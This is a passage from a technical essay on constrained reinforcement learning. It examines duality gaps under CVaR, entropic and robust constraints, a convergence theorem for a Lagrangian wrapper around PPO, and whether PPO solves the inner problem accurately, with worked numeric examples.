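$$P^\star \ \ge\ \max_{t \in \mathcal{I}} \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \max_\theta \mathcal{L}(\pi_\theta, t, \lambda)\ \ge\ P^\star - O\!\left(\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

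The loss they describe as negligible can be large, because the last term hides a constant. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step until it slips into a state with no further reward, and its network can't reduce the probability of slipping below 0.0005 per step, which is compatible with $\epsilon = 0.001$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a policy that never slips is worth 100 and the network's best policy is worth 95.3. The loss is 4.7, while $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ is only 0.1. When values are discounted sums over a long horizon, the constant has to contain another factor of about $1/(1-\gamma)$.

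The theorem also assumes that training finds the best $\theta$ for each $t$ and $\lambda$. It shows that the network is flexible enough, but not that PPO can find the right parameters.

Lee and colleagues leave open whether full strong duality holds unconditionally, meaning that one can also swap the minimum over $\lambda$ with the maximum over $t$. The counterexample of Kalogerias and Pougkakiotis implies that it doesn't hold in general. Their problem has no states, so one can read it as a task with a single state and the same actions at every step. The occupancy measure is then a distribution over actions, the per-step CVaR is the CVaR of the cost under that distribution, and the duality gap is $(1-\beta)c$, apart from the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ that turns per-step values into discounted sums. Full strong duality therefore needs conditions beyond bounded rewards and Slater's condition.

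### Averaging before measuring risk

Kalogerias and Pougkakiotis also give conditions that restore strong duality. They split the randomness into two parts, $H$ and $U$, average the performance over $U$ for each value of $H$, and apply the risk measure only to what remains:

$$\rho\big(\mathbb{E}[f \mid H]\big).$$

The risk measure $\rho$ can be any convex risk measure, including CVaR, and the performance function $f$ can be non-convex or even discontinuous. Apart from Slater's condition, the main requirements are that no single value of $U$ has positive probability given $H$, and that the set of policies is decomposable. A set is decomposable if switching between two of its policies based on what the agent observes always gives another policy in the set.

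Policies A and B show why this works. Let $H$ decide whether B incurs its cost of 2, and let $U$ be the coin that chooses between the policies. Averaging over the coin first turns the mixture into the split investment described above, with costs of 1.5 and 0.5 and a CVaR of 1. Because mixing now averages the policies' costs within each scenario, the convexity of CVaR ensures that the mixture's CVaR is at most the weighted average of the policies' CVaRs.

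With averaging over the policy's own randomness, the constraint no longer protects against an unlucky draw of the action, only against unlucky circumstances. This suits wireless communication, one of the paper's applications, where signal strength fluctuates quickly around a level that changes slowly. A transmission averages over the quick fluctuations anyway, so only the slow changes pose a risk.

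Decomposability rules out sets that contain only continuous policies, because switching between two continuous policies can create a jump. If performance depends continuously on the policy, a second theorem covers policy sets that come arbitrarily close to decomposable ones, including some fixed-size neural networks. Both theorems concern one-off decisions under randomness that the policy does not influence. In reinforcement learning, the policy affects which states the agent visits, so the theorems do not directly apply to the wrapper.

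### Entropic risk and histories

Constraints on the risk of the whole return face a further obstacle. In *Online Learning in Risk Sensitive constrained MDP*, Ghosh and Moharrami (2025) explain why the usual primal-dual analysis fails for an agent that maximises its expected total reward while keeping the entropic risk of a second total, $G$, above a set level.

With expected rewards, the Lagrangian reduces to a single combined reward per step. The logarithm and exponential in entropic risk prevent this, and the original state may no longer contain enough information to choose the best action. In the OCE formula with a fixed threshold, the constraint adds a penalty proportional to $\mathbb{E}[e^{-\eta G}]$. If the agent has already collected $G_0$, the penalty on later rewards is multiplied by $e^{-\eta G_0}$. This factor doesn't affect the choice of action when entropic risk is the only objective,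 because it multiplies the whole objective, but when the objective also includes an expected reward, it changes the balance between the two. At $\eta = 0.1$, an agent that has already collected 10 should give the constraint 37% as much weight as an agent that has collected nothing.

Ghosh and Moharrami solve this part of the problem by adding the remaining budget to the state, as in the return-based wrappers described earlier. Strong duality is still not guaranteed, because the best starting budget depends on the policy and the constraint is still not linear in the occupancy measure of the enlarged problem. Without strong duality they have no bound on the best multiplier, so they cap $\lambda$ at a chosen value and base their analysis on that cap. They prove that the average shortfall in reward and the average violation per episode both tend to zero. But the bounds contain the factor $(e^{\eta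 H}-1)/\eta$, where $H$ is now the number of steps. For $\eta = 0.1$ and 100 steps this factor is about 220,000, so the guarantee is of little use for long episodes. They also assume that some policy based on the state and the budget solves the enlarged problem, and leave finding a condition that ensures this to future work.

The approach of Lee and colleagues should also help here. For a fixed starting budget, the enlarged problem is an ordinary constrained problem with expected rewards, so Paternain and colleagues' argument applies if Slater's condition holds. The wrapper would then have to search over starting budgets.

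### Constraints that must hold for the worst model

CVaR is also the worst mean over a set of alternative probability distributions, so a CVaR constraint resembles a requirement that a limit hold for every model in some set. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) study this kind of requirement in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*. They evaluate the reward and each constraint under its own worst-case transition probabilities, and prove that the duality gap can then be positive.

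Their example has two states. The agent earns the main reward in state $s_0$ and the constrained reward in state $s_1$, from which it always returns to $s_0$. In $s_0$ it can stay or try to move to $s_1$, which succeeds with an unknown probability between 0.25 and 0.75. The worst case for the main reward is when attempts usually succeed, and the worst case for the constraint is when they usually fail. With $\gamma = 0.5$ and a required level of 0.1 for the constrained reward, their formulas give a best value of 1.727 and a dual value of 1.755.

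The gap here comes from how the agent randomises. It can meet the constraint exactly and earn the dual value of 1.755 by choosing at random, once per episode, whether to always try to move (45% chance) or always stay (55%). If the transition probabilities were known, a policy that chooses its actions from the current state alone could reproduce the average effect of that random choice. When they are uncertain, such a policy can match it for one model but not for both worst cases together.

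*Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that limits on the highest cost within an episode can also leave a positive duality gap, even when Slater's condition holds, because the maximum along a trajectory is not linear in the occupancy measure.

Ma and colleagues add that a primal-dual method may still converge to the right policy when the gap is positive, but the usual proof no longer applies. Their own algorithm doesn't use multipliers. When the policy violates a constraint by more than a tolerance, the algorithm updates the policy to reduce that violation. Otherwise, it updates the policy to increase the reward, and it keeps a record of the best acceptable policy so far. Its guarantee does not depend on duality, but it leaves an error proportional to how much the possible models differ, which more training does not remove.

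## What the convergence theorem for the wrapper proves

Strong duality compares the values of two problems. It doesn't show that small gradient steps on $t$ and $\lambda$, with PPO in between, ever reach a solution. For CVaR constraints, an earlier paper, *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015), proves that a simpler algorithm converges in the limit.

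### Three speeds

The algorithm minimises an expected total cost while limiting the CVaR of a second cost, summed over the episode. In each round, it runs several episodes with the current policy, then takes one gradient step each for the threshold, the policy and the multiplier, with no inner solver. All three step sizes shrink, but at different rates. In round $k$ they could be $k^{-0.6}$ for the threshold, $k^{-0.8}$ for the policy and $k^{-1}$ for the multiplier. By round 100,000, these would be 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.00001.

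The variables change at different speeds, so the proof can treat them one at a time. The threshold moves fastest, and the policy and the multiplier stay nearly fixed while it settles at its quantile. The policy moves with the threshold already at its best value, and the multiplier moves with both the threshold and the policy settled. In the limit of small steps, each variable follows a differential equation, and the Lagrangian measures progress along it. Chow and colleagues conclude that, with probability one, the policy converges to a local optimum of the constrained problem.

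The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, episodes of bounded length, action probabilities that vary smoothly with the policy's parameters, and at least one policy strictly within the limit. If the multiplier settles at its cap, the algorithm doubles the cap and continues.

This theorem gives no convergence rate, so it does not bound how far the policy may be from a local optimum after any finite number of rounds. It covers only plain policy-gradient steps, so a wrapper that calls PPO needs a different argument.

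### Folding PPO into a function

Lee and colleagues remove the policy from the analysis by defining

$$f(t,\lambda) = -\max_\theta \mathcal{L}(\pi_\theta, t, \lambda).$$

The wrapper must then solve $\min_t \max_\lambda f(t,\lambda)$. With one constraint and a risk-neutral objective, this problem has two scalar variables, regardless of the network's size. All the difficulty of reinforcement learning is in evaluating $f$ and its gradient.

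For a fixed policy and threshold, the Lagrangian is linear in $\lambda$. A maximum of linear functions is convex, so $f$ is concave in $\lambda$ for any network. It is neither convex nor concave in $t$, because the best policy changes with the threshold. This makes the problem a nonconvex-concave minimax problem. The convergence theorem for the wrapper (Theorem 3.12) extends a result for such problems from *On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems* (Lin, Jin and Jordan, 2019).

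Lin and colleagues analyse a method that takes a descent step in the first variable and an ascent step in the second. With equal step sizes, the method can cycle or diverge. For $f(x,y) = xy$, whose solution is at the origin, every pair of steps of size $\eta$ multiplies the distance from the origin by $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$. Lin and colleagues therefore make the steps in the first variable much smaller than those in the second. In the wrapper, $t$ therefore has to move much more slowly than $\lambda$. Chow and colleagues use the opposite order and update the threshold fastest.

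### Near-stationarity and the Moreau envelope

Let $\Phi(t) = \max_\lambda f(t,\lambda)$. Up to sign, $\Phi(t)$ is the dual value at threshold $t$, so the best threshold minimizes $\Phi$. Finding the global minimum of such a function is NP-hard in general, so the theorem instead concerns finding a point where $\Phi$ is nearly flat.

Flatness needs a careful definition because $\Phi$ can have kinks. If $f(x,y) = xy$ and $y$ must lie between −1 and 1, then $\Phi(x) = |x|$. Its slope is −1 or 1 everywhere except at zero, so a test that requires a slope between −0.1 and 0.1 would reject $x = 0.000001$, which is almost exactly the minimum.

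The Moreau envelope is a smooth substitute for $\Phi$:

$$\Phi_{1/2\ell}(t) = \min_w \left\{\Phi(w) + \ell\,\|w-t\|^2\right\}.$$

The envelope of $\Phi$ at $t$ is the minimum, over all points, of $\Phi$ plus a penalty for the distance from $t$. For $\Phi(x) = |x|$ and $\ell = 1$, the envelope equals $x^2$ for $|x| \le 0.5$ and $|x| - 0.25$ otherwise, so its slope at $x = 0.05$ is 0.1.

A threshold is $\epsilon$-stationary if the envelope's slope there is at most $\epsilon$. In that case, $\Phi$ itself has a slope of at most $\epsilon$ at some point within $\epsilon/(2\ell)$ of the threshold. A kink in $\Phi$ counts as having every slope between those on its two sides. In the example, $x = 0.05$ is 0.1-stationary because it lies 0.05 from the kink at zero.

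This definition requires $\Phi$ to be weakly convex, which means that adding $\frac{\ell}{2}\|t\|^2$ makes it convex. A weakly convex function can have kinks that point down, as in $|x|$, but not up, as in $-|x|$, because adding any multiple of $x^2$ leaves an upward kink in place.

### The theorem and its assumptions

Lee and colleagues prove that the wrapper finds a threshold that is stationary to within a constant times

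$$\sqrt{\epsilon^2 + \delta\ell\,(d_{\mathcal{T}} + d_\Lambda)}$$

after a number of rounds of order

$$\ell^3 d_\Lambda^2\left(\frac{(C^2+N)\,\hat\Delta_\Phi}{\epsilon^6} + \frac{\hat\Delta_0}{\epsilon^4}\right)\max\left\{1, \frac{N}{\epsilon^2}\right\}, \qquad N = \sigma^2+\delta^2.$$

Here $d_{\mathcal{T}}$ and $d_\Lambda$ are the largest distances between two allowed values of $t$ and of $\lambda$. $N$ combines the sampling noise with the solver error $\delta$, which bounds how much an imperfect inner solver distorts the gradients for $t$ and $\lambda$. $\hat\Delta_\Phi$ is the envelope's starting value minus its minimum, and $\hat\Delta_0$ measures how far the initial $\lambda$ is from the best one for the initial $t$. The other constants come from the assumptions. One trajectory per round is enough.

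| Assumption | Use in the proof |
|---|---|
| Rewards are bounded | The best thresholds lie in a bounded interval, so the search can stay there |
| $t$ stays in a compact set $\mathcal{T}$ | Limits the harm from a biased gradient for $t$ |
| $\lambda$ stays in a compact set $\Lambda$ | Keeps $C$ finite and limits how far $\lambda$ has to travel |
| $f$ is $\ell$-smooth: its gradient changes by at most $\ell$ times the distance moved | Makes $\Phi$ weakly convex and limits the step size for $\lambda$ to $1/(2\ell)$ |
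| With an exact solver, sampled gradients are correct on average and have variance at most $\sigma^2$ | Limits the noise in each update |
| The solver error is at most $\delta$ for every $t$ and $\lambda$ | Limits the bias in each update |

The constant $C$, which Lee and colleagues derive from the form of the reward, bounds how fast $f$ can change with $t$. The original theorem of Lin and colleagues leaves the first variable, here $t$, unbounded. The wrapper's version needs a bounded range because a biased gradient can push $t$ the wrong way. The damage is at most $\delta$ times the distance to a better threshold, so bounding the range of $t$ limits it.

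### How the proof works

The proof tracks the envelope from round to round. Let $\Delta_k$ be the expected difference between $\Phi(t_k)$ and $f(t_k, \lambda_k)$, which measures how far the multiplier lags behind its best value for the current threshold. One update of $t$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Phi_{1/2\ell}(t_{k+1}) \le \mathbb{E}\,\Phi_{1/2\ell}(t_k) - \tfrac{\eta_t}{4}\,\mathbb{E}\|\nabla\Phi_{1/2\ell}(t_k)\|^2 + 2\eta_t\ell\,(\Delta_k + \delta d_{\mathcal{T}}) + 3\eta_t^2\ell\,(C^2+N).$$

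The envelope falls in proportion to its squared slope. The lag of the multiplier, the solver's bias and the noise work against this.

The lag is the hard part because the best $\lambda$ can jump from one end of its range to the other when $t$ changes only slightly. Gradient steps could follow small changes in the best $\lambda$, but $f$ is merely concave in $\lambda$, which does not rule out jumps. In the example $f(x,y) = xy$, the best $y$ is −1 for every negative $x$ and 1 for every positive $x$. Lin and colleagues instead rely on the fact that the value $\Phi$ changes only slowly, even when the best $\lambda$ jumps.

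The proof divides the run into blocks of $B$ rounds and, within each block, compares $\lambda$ with a fixed target, the best multiplier for the threshold $t$ at the start of the block. The standard analysis of gradient ascent bounds the average lag behind this target by $d_\Lambda^2/(2B\eta_\lambda)$, plus terms for noise and bias. The target goes out of date as $t$ moves, which adds about $2\eta_t C\sqrt{C^2+N}\,(B+1)$. Longer blocks reduce the first quantity and increase the second. At the best block length, their sum is proportional to $\sqrt{\eta_t/\eta_\lambda}$, so the multiplier keeps up only if $t$ moves much more slowly than $\lambda$.

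The last step adds the inequality for $t$ over all $J$ rounds. The envelope values cancel except for the first and last, and the average squared slope is at most

$$\frac{4\hat\Delta_\Phi}{\eta_t J} + 24\,\ell d_\Lambda\sqrt{\frac{\eta_t}{\eta_\lambda}\,C\sqrt{C^2+N}} + 16\,\ell N\eta_\lambda + 8\,\ell\delta\,(d_{\mathcal{T}}+d_\Lambda),$$

plus smaller terms. The rate follows from making the first three terms about as small as $\epsilon^2$. The noise term requires $\eta_\lambda$ to be of order $\epsilon^2$. The lag term requires $\eta_t/\eta_\lambda$ to be of order $\epsilon^4$, so $\eta_t$ is of order $\epsilon^6$. The first term then requires $J$ to be of order $\epsilon^{-8}$. With exact gradients, $\eta_\lambda$ could stay constant and $\epsilon^{-6}$ rounds would be enough.

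The last term doesn't depend on the step sizes, so it sets an error floor that further training can't remove. With all other constants equal to 1, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the guaranteed accuracy is $\sqrt{0.01+0.02} \approx 0.17$. The floor stays proportional to $\epsilon$ only if $\delta$ shrinks like $\epsilon^2$, and whether PPO can achieve such a small error is a separate question.

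The proof bounds the average squared slope over rounds, which equals the expected squared slope in a round drawn at random, so the algorithm returns the policy from a random round. If this expected value is at most $\epsilon^2$, the slope in the chosen round exceeds $2\epsilon$ with probability at most 25%.

### The rate in numbers

With all constants set to 1, $\epsilon = 0.1$ requires about $10^8$ rounds, each with its own inner solve. Halving $\epsilon$ multiplies the number of rounds by 256. If each inner solve is a single PPO cycle of 2,048 time steps, $10^8$ rounds take about 200 billion steps. Lee and colleagues trained their agents for 5 to 18 million steps. A run of 15 million steps allows at most 7,300 such cycles, which gives $\epsilon \approx 0.33$ by the same calculation.

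The order notation also hides large factors. *Two-Timescale Gradient Descent Ascent Algorithms for Nonconvex Minimax Optimization* (Lin, Jin and Jordan, 2024) gives explicit step sizes for its theorem. With all constants set to 1 and $\epsilon = 0.1$, they are about $3 \times 10^{-4}$ for the second variable and $4 \times 10^{-12}$ for the first. With these step sizes, the first term of the bound above takes about $10^{14}$ rounds to fall to $\epsilon^2$.

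The experiments with the wrapper used equal step sizes for $t$ and $\lambda$. If all constants are also set to 1, the lag term alone is at least 24, while the squared slope of the envelope is at most $C^2 = 1$. The theorem therefore gives no useful bound for the algorithm with these settings.

Nor are the constants close to 1. For one constraint and a risk-averse objective with the same $\beta$, Lee and colleagues derive

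$$C = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(1+\frac{1}{\beta}\right)\sqrt{1+\lambda^2}.$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 1$, this is about 613 for $\beta = 0.3$ and about 14,300 for $\beta = 0.01$. With a risk-neutral objective, as in the experiments, the square root becomes $\lambda$ and the values are 433 and 10,100. The formula is not very loose, because the slope of the transformed reward in $t$ ranges from $1 - 1/\beta$ to 1. Its size can therefore reach $1/\beta - 1$, which is close to $1/\beta + 1$ when $\beta$ is small.

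The number of rounds grows with $C^2$. With the other constants left at 1, it rises from $10^8$ to about $4\times10^{13}$ for $\beta = 0.3$ and $2\times10^{16}$ for $\beta = 0.01$. The variance of the gradient for $t$ can also be large. Suppose that $\beta = 0.3$, $\lambda = 1$ and the threshold is at its quantile, but each trajectory stays entirely above or entirely below the threshold. The gradient from one trajectory is then −233 with probability 0.3 and 100 otherwise, so its variance is about 23,000.

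These figures overstate the difficulty in two ways. A tolerance of 0.1 is very strict when slopes can reach several hundred, and a user could accept a larger one. The theorem also gives an upper bound for the worst problem that meets its assumptions. Lin and colleagues don't claim their method is optimal, and they note that more complicated methods with exact gradients need only about $\epsilon^{-3}$ gradient evaluations. The wrapper may converge much sooner on a real task, but a user can't predict when from the theorem.

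### What near-stationarity leaves open

A stationary threshold can be far from the best one. In the earlier choice between a risky policy and a safe one, the threshold $t = 1$ is exactly stationary, and a wrapper can get stuck there with the risky policy.

The theorem also does not require the multiplier to converge. Lin and colleagues note that their proof allows large changes in the second variable even when the first is nearly stationary. Their method does this on $f(x,y) = xy$ with $y$ between −1 and 1. If the steps for $x$ are 10,000 times smaller than those for $y$, $y$ keeps swinging across its whole range, while every $x$ along the way is nearly stationary and within about 0.01 of zero.

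For the wrapper, a swinging multiplier means that the policy keeps changing. Consider a problem with one decision and two actions. Action $a$ has reward 1 and cost 1, action $b$ has reward 0 and cost 0, and the expected cost may be at most 0.5. The best policy takes $a$ half the time and earns 0.5. If $q$ is the probability of $a$, the dual function is

$$D(\lambda) = \max_{0\le q\le 1}\,\{q + \lambda(0.5 - q)\} = \max\left(1-\tfrac{\lambda}{2},\ \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right).$$

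Its minimum is 0.5, at $\lambda = 1$. There is no duality gap, yet the solver always takes $a$ when $\lambda$ is below 1 and always takes $b$ when it is above. The policy's cost is 0.5 over the limit in the first case, so $\lambda$ rises, and 0.5 under the limit in the second, so $\lambda$ falls. The multiplier therefore keeps crossing 1, and the policy breaks the constraint in about half of all rounds and has zero reward in the rest.

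A policy drawn at random from these rounds has an expected cost of about 0.5 averaged over the draw, but the policy the user receives has a cost of either 1 or 0. The theorem does not guarantee even that average. An ordinary limit on expected cost needs no threshold, so $\Phi$ is a single number here, and the theorem's conclusion holds however $\lambda$ and the policy change.

There is also no guarantee for the final policy, which is the one training usually returns. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) and *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues, 2025) prove such guarantees for limits on expected costs by adding regularisation.

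### A kink at the optimum

The two-action problem also violates the smoothness assumption. The slope of $D$ is $-\frac12$ to the left of $\lambda = 1$ and $\frac12$ to the right. It changes by 1 between $\lambda = 0.999$ and $\lambda = 1.001$, so $\ell$ would have to be at least 500. Closer pairs of points require still larger values, so no finite $\ell$ is enough.

The kink is at the solution because of ties between policies. The slope of the dual function is the slack that the best policy leaves in the constraint, so the slope jumps when two policies tie for the best Lagrangian value but leave different amounts of slack. Lu and colleagues make this point about constrained problems in general, whose best policies are often random. If the solution has to mix two policies, the correct multiplier is the one at which they tie.

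Their remedy is entropy regularisation, which adds a bonus of $\tau$ times the policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness. In the two-action problem, the best policy then takes $a$ with probability

$$q = \frac{1}{1+e^{(\lambda-1)/\tau}},$$

which falls gradually as $\lambda$ increases. The slope of the new dual function is $\frac12 - q$, and it changes at a rate of at most $1/(4\tau)$, so the function is smooth with $\ell = 1/(4\tau)$. At $\lambda = 1$ the policy takes $a$ exactly half the time, as it should.

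The number of rounds in the theorem grows with $\ell^3$. At $\tau = 0.01$, $\ell$ is 25 and the number of rounds rises by a factor of 15,625, from $10^8$ to about $1.6\times10^12$. The multiplier $\lambda$ must also stay within 0.002 of 1 to keep the expected cost between 0.45 and 0.55. A larger $\tau$ relaxes both requirements, but in problems with more choices it also shifts the solution towards random behaviour that earns less reward. Lee and colleagues set PPO's entropy bonus to zero in their experiments.

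The kink also violates an assumption of the older theory. The two-time-scale result that Chow and colleagues describe requires the limit of the faster variable to change continuously with the slower one. Here the policy is the faster variable, and its limit jumps from $a$ to $b$ at $\lambda = 1$.

### Three sufficient conditions and a smoothed algorithm

Lee and colleagues regard the smoothness assumption as mild and give three sets of conditions that imply it. The first requires a single best $\theta$ for every $t$ and $\lambda$. This can be realistic when the policy makes a continuous choice with diminishing returns. Suppose a robot picks a speed $x$ between 0 and 1, with reward $x - x^2/2$ and cost $x$. For any $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, the best speed is $1-\lambda$, which changes gradually enough to satisfy the assumption with $\ell = 1$. In the two-action problem, however, every $q$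 is optimal at $\lambda = 1$, so the first condition fails.

The second set allows several best policies but requires a curvature condition at the optimum and a Łojasiewicz inequality, which bounds the distance from $\theta$ to the nearest optimum by a constant times a power of the loss in value. The constants must be the same for all $t$ and $\lambda$. With $q$ itself as the parameter and $\lambda$ slightly below 1, the policy $q = 0$ is at distance 1 from the optimum at $q = 1$, but its loss in value is only $1-\lambda$. As $\lambda$ approaches 1, the loss goes to zero and the distance does not, so no constant works for all multipliers. Lee and colleagues note that the inequality holds for broad classes of well-behaved functions. This Lagrangian is well behaved, since it is linear in $q$ and in $\lambda$ separately, and it satisfies the inequality at each fixed $\lambda$, but the constant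 depends on $\lambda$.

The third set consists of more technical conditions from earlier work on optimisation. The dual function of the two-action problem is not smooth, so any conditions that imply smoothness must fail there.

For cases where none of the conditions hold, Lee and colleagues propose a smoothed algorithm. It shifts $t$ and $\lambda$ by random amounts of size up to $\mu$ before calling the solver, so it works with an average of $f$ over nearby points. In the two-action problem, the slope of the averaged dual function rises steadily from $-\frac12$ at $1-\mu$ to $\frac12$ at $1+\mu$, so the function is smooth with $\ell = 1/(2\mu)$. At $\mu = 0.01$, $\ell$ is 50 and the bound grows by a factor of 125,000. Each update also needs two inner solves instead of one.

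This meets the assumption but does not fix the policy. At $\lambda = 1$, the random shift is equally likely to give a value below or above 1, and the solver still returns either $a$ or $b$. Entropy regularisation makes the policy itself a mixture, whereas the smoothed algorithm only randomises which pure policy the solver returns. The claim that one can assume smoothness almost without loss of generality is therefore fair for the theorem's conclusion about $t$, although smoothing requires many more rounds, but the loss is substantial for a user who needs a policy that meets the constraint.

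Another option would be to drop the smoothness assumption. The extended analysis of Lin and colleagues covers functions with kinks and keeps the order $\epsilon^{-8}$, with adjusted step sizes. It requires $f$ to change at a bounded rate and to be weakly convex in the first variable and concave in the second. The kink in $\lambda$ then causes no problem, because $f$ is always concave in $\lambda$.

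The extended theorem does not apply, however, to a wrapper whose solver switches abruptly from one policy to another as the threshold $t$ moves. In the example of the risky and the safe policy, the best policy switches at a threshold of about 0.89. The best value falls with a slope of −9 before that point and rises with a slope of 0.5 after it. Since $f$ has the opposite sign, its kink points up, which weak convexity does not allow. Gradient steps move away from such a peak, so it may do little harm in practice.

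## Whether PPO solves the inner problem well enough

The convergence theorem for the wrapper relies on PPO returning a near-optimal policy for any $t$ and $\lambda$ it is given. Specifically, Assumption 3.6 of Lee and colleagues requires that, for every allowed pair $(t,\lambda)$, the gradients with respect to $t$ and $\lambda$ under PPO's policy lie within $\delta$ of the gradients under a policy that maximises the Lagrangian.

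Some $\delta$ always exists when rewards are bounded, so only its size matters. In the Hopper task at $t=-0.7$, a robot that always runs at its top speed of 1.48 and one that stays below 0.7 give multiplier gradients that differ by $\lvert 100 \times 0.78/0.3\rvert = 260$. With a $\delta$ that large, the theorem gives no useful guarantee. PPO must achieve a much smaller $\delta$ at every $t$ and $\lambda$ the wrapper might reach.

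### PPO as gradient ascent on ageing data

Döring and colleagues analyse PPO as ordinary policy-gradient ascent in which most steps follow a slightly wrong gradient. They assume finitely many states and actions, episodes of fixed length and bounded rewards. They also assume that the score function, which is the gradient of an action's log-probability with respect to $\theta$, is bounded and Lipschitz continuous in $\theta$, and that the critic's advantage estimates are bounded and have bounded bias.

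The wrapper's modified reward is bounded if $t$ and $\lambda$ are, but the bound grows with $\lambda/\beta$. The score condition is harder to meet. Lee and colleagues draw actions from a normal distribution with a learned mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The score with respect to the mean is $(a-\mu)/\sigma^2$, so an action two standard deviations above the mean has a score of 20 at $\sigma=0.1$ and 200 at $\sigma=0.01$. The score has no bound that holds for all actions, and the robot's actions are continuous anyway.

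Let $J$ be the objective, here the Lagrangian at fixed $t$ and $\lambda$, and let $g(\theta,\theta_{\text{old}})$ be the surrogate gradient, the one PPO follows when it reuses data from $\theta_{\text{old}}$. Döring and colleagues prove that

$$\left|\nabla J(\theta) - g(\theta,\theta_{\text{old}})\right| \le R\,|\theta-\theta_{\text{old}}|$$

for some constant $R$. The error is zero when the data are fresh and grows at most linearly with the distance from the policy that collected them.

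A two-step task shows why PPO's surrogate gradient becomes inaccurate as the policy changes. The agent advances from the first state with probability $p$ and from the second with probability $q$, and it earns 1 if it advances twice. The objective is $J=pq$, so the gradient with respect to $(p,q)$ is $(q,p)$. PPO uses the old policy's advantages and its frequency of reaching the second state, so the surrogate gradient stays at $(q_{\text{old}},p_{\text{old}})$. If both probabilities rise from 0.30 to 0.36, the true gradient becomes $(0.36,0.36)$ while the surrogate gradient remains $(0.30,0.30)$, an error equal in size to the change in $(p,q)$.

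### What the two terms of the bound mean

With exact surrogate gradients, $C$ cycles of $K$ steps each and a step size $\eta$ below $1/L$, where $L$ is the smoothness constant of $J$, some policy along the way satisfies

$$|\nabla J(\theta)|^2 \le \frac{2\Delta_0}{\eta KC} + \frac{(\eta RG)^2}{6}\,(2K-1)(K-1).$$

$\Delta_0$ is the gap between the best value and the starting value, and $G$ bounds the size of the surrogate gradient. The first term is the usual bound for gradient ascent and falls with the total number of steps. The second term comes from reusing data as the parameters change, and it does not shrink with more cycles. After $k$ steps of a cycle, the parameters have moved by at most $\eta kG$, so the gradient's error is at most $R\eta kG$. Averaging the square of this bound over the cycle gives the second term.

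Suppose all the constants are 1, the step size is $3\times10^{-4}$ and there are 1,000 cycles. With one step per cycle the bound is 6.7, which is uninformative because the squared gradient is at most 1. With 320 steps per cycle, as in the experiments of Lee and colleagues, the bound is 0.024, and with 3,200 it rises to 0.31. Reusing data helps most when the step size is smaller than it could have been. With the best step size, extra steps can hurt. On $-x^2$, for example, a single exact step reaches the maximum, and any biased step after it moves away from it.

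The version for sampled data keeps both effects and adds others. A narrower clipping range makes the bound worse, because clipping discards more of the gradient. Two further terms do not shrink with training. One falls only as the batch size grows, and the other depends on the critic's bias. For episodes of 1,000 steps, scores of at most 1 and a critic bias of 0.01, the critic's term alone is $12\times1000^2\times0.01^2=1200$, so the bound allows a slope of about 35. Döring and colleagues call all their constants huge and recommend reading the theorem for its structure, and I agree.

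### How the analysed method differs from common PPO

Döring and colleagues analyse a version of PPO with symmetric clipping, which drops a sample's gradient whenever its probability ratio leaves the range $[1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon]$, whatever the sign of the advantage. In the earlier example, the probability of a good action had fallen from 0.30 to 0.15. Standard PPO can still use that sample to raise the probability, but the analysed version drops the sample's gradient until other updates bring the ratio back into range.

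They also multiply the contribution of step $\tau$ by $\gamma^\tau$, as the policy gradient of a discounted objective requires. Most implementations leave this factor out. Döring and colleagues consider the omission harmless, but in a wrapper it makes the inner solver and the outer updates emphasise different parts of the episode. The gradients for $t$ and $\lambda$ come mostly from early steps, while a PPO implementation without the factor gives step 900 as much weight as step 1.

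The analysis also assumes plain gradient steps, but Lee and colleagues use Adam, which rescales the step for each parameter, and cap the gradient norm at 0.5.

### Learned critics and earlier proofs

It is a strong assumption that the critic's bias is small and fixed, since the critic has to learn while the policy changes. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (Su, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analyses the critic and policy together and keeps PPO's clipping rule. It jointly bounds the average squared policy gradient and the critic's error. Its conditions include a critic that can represent the true values, a minimum probability for every relevant action, and a limit $\kappa$ on the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the one that collected the data.

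If the step sizes and $\kappa$ shrink at suitable rates and the batches grow, both errors fall like $T^{-2/5}$ in the number of updates $T$. With fixed settings, an error floor remains, and the part due to clipping is proportional to $\kappa(1+1/\varepsilon)^2$. At $\varepsilon=0.2$ and $\kappa=0.01$, this part of the bound is about 11.5 times the largest squared gradient that the assumptions allow. It falls below that maximum only if $\kappa$ is under 0.0009.

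How PPO combines the critic's predictions also matters. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) averages estimates that look 1, 2, 3 or more steps ahead, with geometrically falling weights. Döring and colleagues point out that cutting the average off at the end of an episode moves all the leftover weight to the longest estimate. With the usual decay factor of 0.95 and ten steps to go, that estimate gets 63% of the weight. Rescaling the weights would reduce that to 8%. On LunarLander, a simulated landing task, the rescaled version learned substantially faster over 20 runs. Return-based wrappers give the whole reward at the last step, so they may be especially sensitive to this choice.

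Earlier proofs covered methods that differ more from PPO as commonly used. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2019) proved global convergence for a neural-network variant by treating it as mirror descent, which multiplies each action's probability by an exponential of its estimated value. *PPO-Clip Attains Global Optimality* (2024) also uses mirror descent, and trains a network to match the resulting policy. Jin, Li and Wang (2023) kept the clipping and the repeated updates, but proved only convergence to a stationary point, up to a bias. *Sample-Efficient Model Predictive Control via Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a similar result for a planning method, assuming that every round finds a global maximum of the clipped objective or at least improves it enough.

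### Stationary policies that are far from optimal

A policy can have a small gradient and still perform badly. Suppose a softmax policy (one that turns a score for each action into probabilities) chooses between two actions with rewards 1 and 0, and picks the better one with probability $p$. The gradient of its expected reward with respect to the difference in scores is $p(1-p)$. At $p=0.01$ the gradient is 0.0099, although the policy earns only 1% of the possible reward on average.

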